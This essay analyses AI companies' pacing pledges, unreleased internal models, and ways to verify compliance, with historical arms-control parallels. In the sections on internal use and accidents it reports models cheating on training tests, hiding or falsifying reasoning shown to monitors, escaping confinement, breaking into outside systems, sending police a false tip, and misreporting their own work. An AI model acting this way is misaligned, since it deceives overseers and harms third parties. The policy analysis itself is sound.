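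Anthropic's reasoning is also in some tension with its strategy of pulling other companies towards safer practices. Amodei thinks this strategy works partly because recruits tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If that is right, a pause might also have put pressure on competitors. But a company gives up far more by pausing than by adopting most of the practices that have spread this way, so there is reason to doubt that competitors would have copied it.

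An appendix to the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

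Anthropic's promise somewhat resembles a reserve, but it gives competitors no reason to hold back. A rival can release Anthropic from the promise by catching up, even without deploying anything.

Uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place, because OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it relaxes them. But Anthropic has to restrain itself only if it has clear evidence that it is alone, so the same uncertainty leaves it free to proceed. There is plenty of uncertainty when the leading companies keep their best models unreleased.

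The other part of the condition may be close to being met. One of Anthropic's two tests for a highly capable model is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

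Anthropic also says the appendix is meant to keep the company in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This is probably the closest any AI company has come to promising to hold back as long as its rivals do. But the promise is about safety standards, so Anthropic could still deploy a model that met them. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether other developers are following the recommendations.

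Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve its risk reports. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve. Anthropic must also analyse the competition and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. In some cases it must let outside reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements, though the reviewers cannot block anything. These checks are stronger than OpenAI's. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic need not publish a change before the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026.

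### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. Google recommends some protections for the whole industry because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It says its own use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In principle, Google could also tighten its protections as others tightened theirs, but it does not promise to. The framework does not specify which developers matter or how similar their protections must be, so Google's internal councils make these judgements.

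Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has no separate clause about rivals, but one of its definitions could have a similar effect. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Once another company has released a model that enables the same attack, Meta can argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely. Meta could then continue development without saying it had relaxed its policy, whereas OpenAI would have to announce a change.

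### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist promised in *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). Scaling means using more computing power to make models more capable, so the promise mainly concerns models that do not exist yet. "Unilaterally" means that OpenAI would not wait for rivals to act, but "as needed" leaves open what would make a halt necessary and when it would end. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, not Pachocki, would make that decision.

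OpenAI had already done some of this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also put on hold its largest planned training run of this kind while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent. OpenAI said it took these steps because of the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of its coming model, Astra, and did not mention competitors.

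OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much room it had left itself. On 7 August it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. In that case, the framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The stronger isolation and monitoring it introduced in those weeks may have been adequate, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided whether it had met it.

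Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds a circular argument in Pachocki's essay. The essay's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI, yet Pachocki also wants companies to slow down until safety research catches up. He hopes companies will commonly slow down voluntarily until there are mandatory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

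Amodei's two essays on pacing, from September and November, combine steps Anthropic is taking with rules he wants for every frontier company. The table separates the steps from the rules, using Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Giving them access | The same access at every frontier company |
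| Using a new model to improve its successors | Waiting 14 days | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Training | Delaying its next model by at least six weeks | Limits on training models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities |
| Release | Pausing general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Testing by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release |

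None of the steps in the middle column depends on what rivals do. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

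Häggström objects that Amodei recommends a long wait but adopts a short one. Even if six more generations of models would pass before people lost control, and nothing else advanced during the waits, waiting 14 days each time would delay that loss by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

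Instead of adopting the longer wait alone or hoping for a law, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days for as long as OpenAI and Google did the same. Neither essay appears to offer this, and antitrust law may be one reason. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. American regulators can treat even a public offer to a competitor as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. A court might view a safety promise more leniently than an offer about prices. Still, reserving the right to respond to a rival carries less legal risk than offering to hold back if the rival does, which may help explain why the first kind of clause is much more common.

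In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also thinks outside monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. The February rewrite supports the point about revision. The training delay is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic backs only measures that benefit it, although Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

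Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but considers even the safety standard it is aiming for "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's admission that a company can get others to adopt safer practices without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still keep much of its influence, which weakens the argument that it has to keep up with its competitors.

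### American policy on autonomous weapons

The United States has taken a similar position on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, does not ban them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

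U.S. officials have suggested that any further restraint depends on what adversaries do. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except where events moved faster than people could react. He added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete. The Congressional Research Service has reported similar statements from other senior leaders, who said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its adversaries did.

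These statements warn of what the United States might do, but they do not promise that it will abstain as long as China and Russia do. Neither country could therefore count on American restraint in return for its own. In 2021 a national commission on AI, whose vice chair was Work, advised against supporting a global ban, partly because it doubted that Russia or China would comply. Checking compliance would be hard, because a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into one that does not.

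It is also hard to tell whether an adversary has already delegated the decision to attack to a machine. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator who chose the target. An American official who wanted autonomous weapons could call that delegation, while one who opposed them could answer that a person had made the decision. The Pentagon would settle the question itself. A December 2023 law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, so Congress might have to object after the change had been made.

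American policy on nuclear weapons is firmer. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and it did not make this depend on Russia or China. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States could promise this unconditionally probably because it had little to gain from automating the decision, even if a rival did. In a battle between drones, by contrast, the side that waits for human approval may lose.

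## Unreleased models used inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Most promises by AI companies concern when they will train or release a model. They have promised much less about how their own staff may use a finished model before its release. This gap became serious in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic used their unreleased models heavily.

### The debate over keeping models internal

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published an account by Mills based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. One reason is that more capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safeguards.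 Developers used to catch this by reading the model's step-by-step reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or give the monitors a false version.

Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some thought narrow products for office work, science or mathematics could be a compromise, giving customers some of a model's abilities without open access to it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares this approach to the restricted access that both companies gave early users of previous models. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. The US government was unlikely to welcome a halt in training. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't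 pause", arguing that China wouldn't.

OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. It added that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delayed training run. Anthropic's reply addresses the problem more directly, because slower releases don't restrict a model already running inside the company.

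Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But some staff had said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported Coxon. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

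### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI had already held back one finished model. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, because, as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

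Beaumont calls this a delay, and Zeff calls it a cancellation. Cancellation seems more accurate, because OpenAI turned to later models that it expected to be more capable. By 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models.

OpenAI sacrificed an October launch, but its decision had nothing to do with what competitors were doing, and it was not keeping the model ready in case one of them released something similar. Cancelling a release also does not stop a developer's staff from using the model.

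### What unreleased models did for their makers

Mathematics gives outsiders the clearest view of how strong these models are. Five days after putting GPT-6 Astra on sale, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios. In November, an unreleased Claude helped to prove another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who guided the work, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously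 but not smoothly.

Unlike a proof, which brings prestige, help with AI research gives a company a direct advantage over its competitors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. Staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed 23 percent of them unaided in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better models may explain only part of the increase, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned which ones to hand over.

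The agents were also much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

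OpenAI's staff evidently still find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but it seems unlikely that anyone would have given that answer a year earlier.

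Staff probably get these models well before customers do. Spending per researcher jumped in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that employees first got GPT-6 Astra then. OpenAI released the model in September, so if the guess is right, employees had it about five weeks before anyone else. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, points out that early access gives a company time to work out how to use a model in research, and that a large computing budget lets it apply those methods at scale.

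The best evidence on how this affects the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When it included other developers' models, the speedup was only 1.4 times, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. This was not a controlled experiment, and faster progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

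Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders who looked only at those models could have missed the faster trend, which becomes clear once the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore believes that what it has learned from its internal work would help competitors considerably.

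### How a research lead compounds

A developer with a better model can write code, run experiments and find faults faster, so it finishes the next model sooner. That model then speeds up work on the one after it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict this process could compress many years of progress into months.

Suppose that two developers follow the same path, one of them four months behind, and that each one's pace of research doubles every year. Let *s(u)* be the leader's pace in month *u*, where 1 is its pace today. The leader's advantage in month *t* is all the progress it has made in the previous four months:

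$$D(t)=\int_{t-4}^{t} s(u)\,du, \qquad s(u)=2^{u/12}$$

The leader's advantage, measured in months of progress at today's pace, is about 3.6 now, 7.1 in a year and 14.3 in two years. The follower remains four months behind on the calendar, but each month contains more progress. The larger advantage matters most where two systems compete directly, as when one company's model attacks software that another company's model defends.

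None of this requires the leader to sell anything, and withholding the model could help the leader. Withholding prevents distillation, and smaller developers that rent the leader's models have to do their research with older ones. The leader can also use the chips that would have served customers to run experiments. But it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips, so withholding helps most if the leader can still earn enough from its weaker models.

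The pace may also stop doubling. If AI cannot speed up half of the work in a research project, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the overall pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this kind of limit to Anthropic's coding figures, although some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, and notes that computing power also limits progress. A leader would reach these limits first, giving its rivals a chance to catch up.

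### Accidents during testing and internal use

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to confine them, showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI also discovered in July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Before its September training pause, OpenAI disclosed further cases, including agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation.

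By September, Anthropic had disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to conceal what they had done.

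In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. However, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

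Some of the models in Anthropic's incidents, including the one that contacted the police, were already available to customers. These cases are therefore better evidence about how developers test and use models than about secrecy. But a developer would also have to test a model it held in reserve, and that model would probably be more capable than these. Customers couldn't misuse it, but fewer outsiders could notice if something went wrong.

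The harm so far has been small compared with what the companies fear. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to safely reach AI that fully automates AI improvement.

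### Who gains when the best models stay inside

If only the companies that built the strongest models can use them, a few executives and researchers gain abilities that no government, university or competitor has. They could use these abilities to enter other industries, find weaknesses in other people's software or plan how to influence regulation. Officials trying to supervise the companies might have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their models can do.

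That account can leave things out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic accepts that there is a wider problem, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI leads, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

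Releasing a model spreads power less than it might seem to. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. A customer with access to the same model would still be far behind its maker. An unrestricted release would also give more power to some criminals. The case against keeping models for internal use is strongest when they are never released, because outsiders then never get even last year's model.

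The public also loses whatever good it could have done with the model. It probably lost little when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, since users had a newer model within weeks of the planned launch. It would lose much more under a permanent policy, although a company can share some benefits without sharing the model. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, and anyone can use them. It withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, so outsiders could check the work without access to the model.

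This works for proofs and perhaps for drug candidates or software fixes, but much less well for a doctor, a small business or a local government with a problem the company has never heard of. Narrow products would reach some of them, but the company would decide which problems were worth a product.

### What a reserve would have to forbid

A developer that pledged not to sell a model would concede little to competitors, because it could still use the model to build a better one. Competitors might even prefer a release, because they could then at least study the model and estimate how far behind they were.

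The pledge would therefore also have to forbid using the model for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this briefly, but OpenAI's experience in August suggests that restricting a single model may not be enough. On 7 August OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Its allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction.

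A developer that put its best model in reserve could use its second best for research instead, and if the two were close in ability, its research would hardly slow down. To prevent this, the pledge would have to cover every model above a stated level of capability or limit the total computing power used for research. It would also need a strict definition of research. Developers often learn how to make models more useful while working to make them safer, so an exemption for safety research could let much of the forbidden work continue.

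Forbidding anyone to run the model would be simpler and would remove the risk of another escape. But the developer could not look for faults in the model or improve its safeguards, and if a rival deployed, the developer would have to release a model it knew little about. The ban also would not undo the risks the developer had already taken in training, since a model has to run during reinforcement learning.

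The most workable version would forbid sale, research and any other productive use, and allow only safety tests with a fixed amount of computing power. The developer could not use the results to train other models. It would also have to run the tests on machines with no internet connection, and check that they were disconnected, because the Claude models that broke into outside systems had been told they were in a simulation.

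## Checking that a capability is not being used: biological weapons and AI models

A pledge to run a withheld model only in offline safety tests would mean little unless rivals could tell whether the company was keeping the pledge. Biological weapons are the most discouraging precedent. The United States gave them up in 1969 and much of the world soon agreed to ban them, but the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history and hid it for most of two decades.

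### The American renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He did not make this depend on what the Soviet Union did. American planners had little use for weapons that acted slowly and depended on the weather, and they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

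The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether a flask of it is legal can depend on what its owner intends to do with it. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

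The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons work. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height. One Biopreparat plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made roughly 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in about seven months of wartime mobilisation. The plant kept most of this capacity idle in peacetime, which made it a kind of reserve, but it could not deter anybody because it was secret.

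In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the team that disproved it. In 1994 the team published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Until then, the American government had strongly suspected the military for 13 years but could not prove it, even though the accident had killed dozens of people in a large city.

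Defectors exposed the programme after satellites had failed to. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that Western intelligence had badly underestimated. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine research, but their hosts kept them out of some rooms and denied working on weapons. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. Russia has still not opened its main military biological laboratories to Western inspectors.

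### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

Alibek wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick to better hide American work. The American government may have encouraged this belief, even while keeping its promise. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that American agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme.

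But the disbelief also suited the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and justified its budget by a supposed American threat. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that it did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes how ambitious scientists persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce a new class of weapons, an argument that didn't depend on what the Americans were doing.

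The evidence does not show which motive mattered more, and either may have led to the same Soviet decision. Leaders who disbelieved Nixon thought they had to match a hidden American programme, while any who believed him could expect to be the only ones with the weapons. A conditional American promise would not obviously have helped, because until Pasechnik defected, Washington could not have shown that the Soviet Union had broken the condition.

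### Missiles that inspectors could count

Missile treaties worked much better, mainly because missiles are large, few and built in known factories. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant around the clock for 13 years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the legal SS-25. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off, without opening the missiles.

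New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, the hosts opened its front end, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which stayed under covers. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that such measurements are physical and that experts on both sides can check them against an agreed standard. AI has no equivalent, because researchers who study the inside of models can't yet produce evidence about what a model will do that the whole field would accept. In this respect a model resembles a culture of anthrax, which is also small, easy to copy and useful for legitimate work, and much depends on the owner's intentions.

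Computing hardware is more like a missile in that it is hard to hide. Training or running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements therefore starts with chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think governments could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with confidence, but warn that many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested.

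### That the model exists and can do what its owner says

A company with a model in reserve makes several claims, some far easier to check than others. The easiest is that the model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal model known only as "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A company can also publish a short code computed from the model's weights, as Anthropic has done for its reports of software flaws. If the company later deploys the model, it can use the code to prove that it already had those weights when it published the code.

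Outsiders can check whether a model has an ability by testing for it. Government institutes and METR already test frontier models before release, and could do the same for a model that nobody plans to release. The tester needs to choose new tasks, because a company could have prepared its model for old ones. The tester also needs to know that no human expert or hidden tool is helping the model.

Doing well on a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that does poorly may have it too. The tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. This matters less for a reserve than for safety, since rivals mainly need to know that the threat is real. A developer that wanted to hide its model's abilities from a regulator would be much harder to catch.

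Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a newer method, a prototype called FlashProve that produces a cryptographic proof of which model gave each reply. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to a set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove that those weights produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

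*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single H100 chip can prove 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion parameters. That is fast enough for a demonstration, but the proofs add 70 to 95 times the normal cost of running the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so a company would probably have to prove only a sample of its replies. If an inspector chose one reply in a thousand for proof, after the company had committed to all its replies, the computing bill would rise by about 7 to 10 percent. If one reply in a hundred came from the wrong model, 300 such checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

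### That the weights are secure

Inspectors can assess how well a company guards its weights, but they can't prove that nobody has stolen them. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft as it would with missing uranium.

Outsiders can still examine the security around a model's weights. They can try to break in, read the records of who has had access, and check the limits on how much data may leave the building. These limits slow theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take nearly 12 days to copy out at one megabyte a second. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it was introducing limits on outgoing data.

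An intruder could try to avoid the limit by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recomputes replies and flags any that differ from what the model should have written by more than normal hardware variation would explain. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the system cut the information an intruder could hide to less than half a percent, which would slow the theft by more than 200 times. The method needs far less computation than FlashProve, but whoever runs the check must have the weights, so it suits a company's own security team or a trusted inspector better than a rival.

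### That nobody outside has it

Rivals can easily tell whether a company has released a model to the public, but private access is harder to rule out. A company might give its reserved model to one large customer or an intelligence agency under a confidentiality agreement. To find out, outsiders would have to rely on contracts, billing records and whatever the customer chose to disclose.

A company could also sell the withheld model's capability through another product. It might train a smaller model on the withheld model's outputs, or secretly use the withheld model to answer the hardest requests sent to an ordinary product. FlashProve could expose the secret substitution, because customers would see that the committed model had not produced the reply. It would not reveal that the smaller model had been trained this way, because every proof would still be valid. An inspector would have to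 examine the smaller model's training data to find out.

### That nobody inside is using it

Internal use matters most to rivals because it can lengthen the owner's lead, and it is also the hardest use to check. A company's own records of what its models have done are one direct source of evidence. Anthropic searched its records after its models broke into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling records for METR noticed the missing set, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

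It is encouraging that preparing material for an outsider helped Anthropic find its own mistake. But the company was looking in good faith and still missed records at first. If a company wanted to hide something, an inspector could read only the logs the company provided. In October METR warned that AI systems may begin to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. That month it also reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

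Inspectors can check the logs against accounts of computing power. If a company declares how many chips it has and what each one is doing, inspectors can compare this with its purchases, electricity use and network traffic, and ask about any chips left over. This works better for detecting hidden training than hidden use. Suppose a company has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of their time, leaving the equivalent of 10,000 chips unexplained. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take two and a half years on these. But if one copy of a finished model runs on 50 chips, the company could run 200 copies at once, each handling many tasks.

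Better instruments could help inspectors check what AI chips are being used for. A device on the cables between chips could record a digital fingerprint of all the data that passes, and inspectors could later rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. Chips could also be designed to report what they are running, or to run only authorised model weights. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have features that let a remote party confirm their identity and the software protecting them. But these features were designed to protect customers from intruders, and a company that owns the building and has months to experiment with the hardware would be much harder to defend against.

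The remaining source of evidence is the staff. Hundreds of people might know that a withheld model was doing research, and it would be hard to stop all of them from talking. But employees' answers are weak evidence about details. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about how much AI was speeding up their work, METR (2026) found that the results revealed little about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Employees could much more easily say whether anyone had used a particular model, though a dishonest company could limit who knew the truth.

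The Soviet case suggests that insiders can reveal what machines do not detect, but that this can take many years. Pasechnik defected some 15 years after Biopreparat began. An employee of an American company can resign and call a journalist far more easily than a Soviet scientist could defect, although confidentiality agreements and valuable shares discourage it. A California law signed in September 2025 gave some protection to employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. An employee who reported only that a company had broken a promise to its competitors might not be covered.

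### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider's evidence depends on access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. METR cautioned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026, METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section did not account for the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

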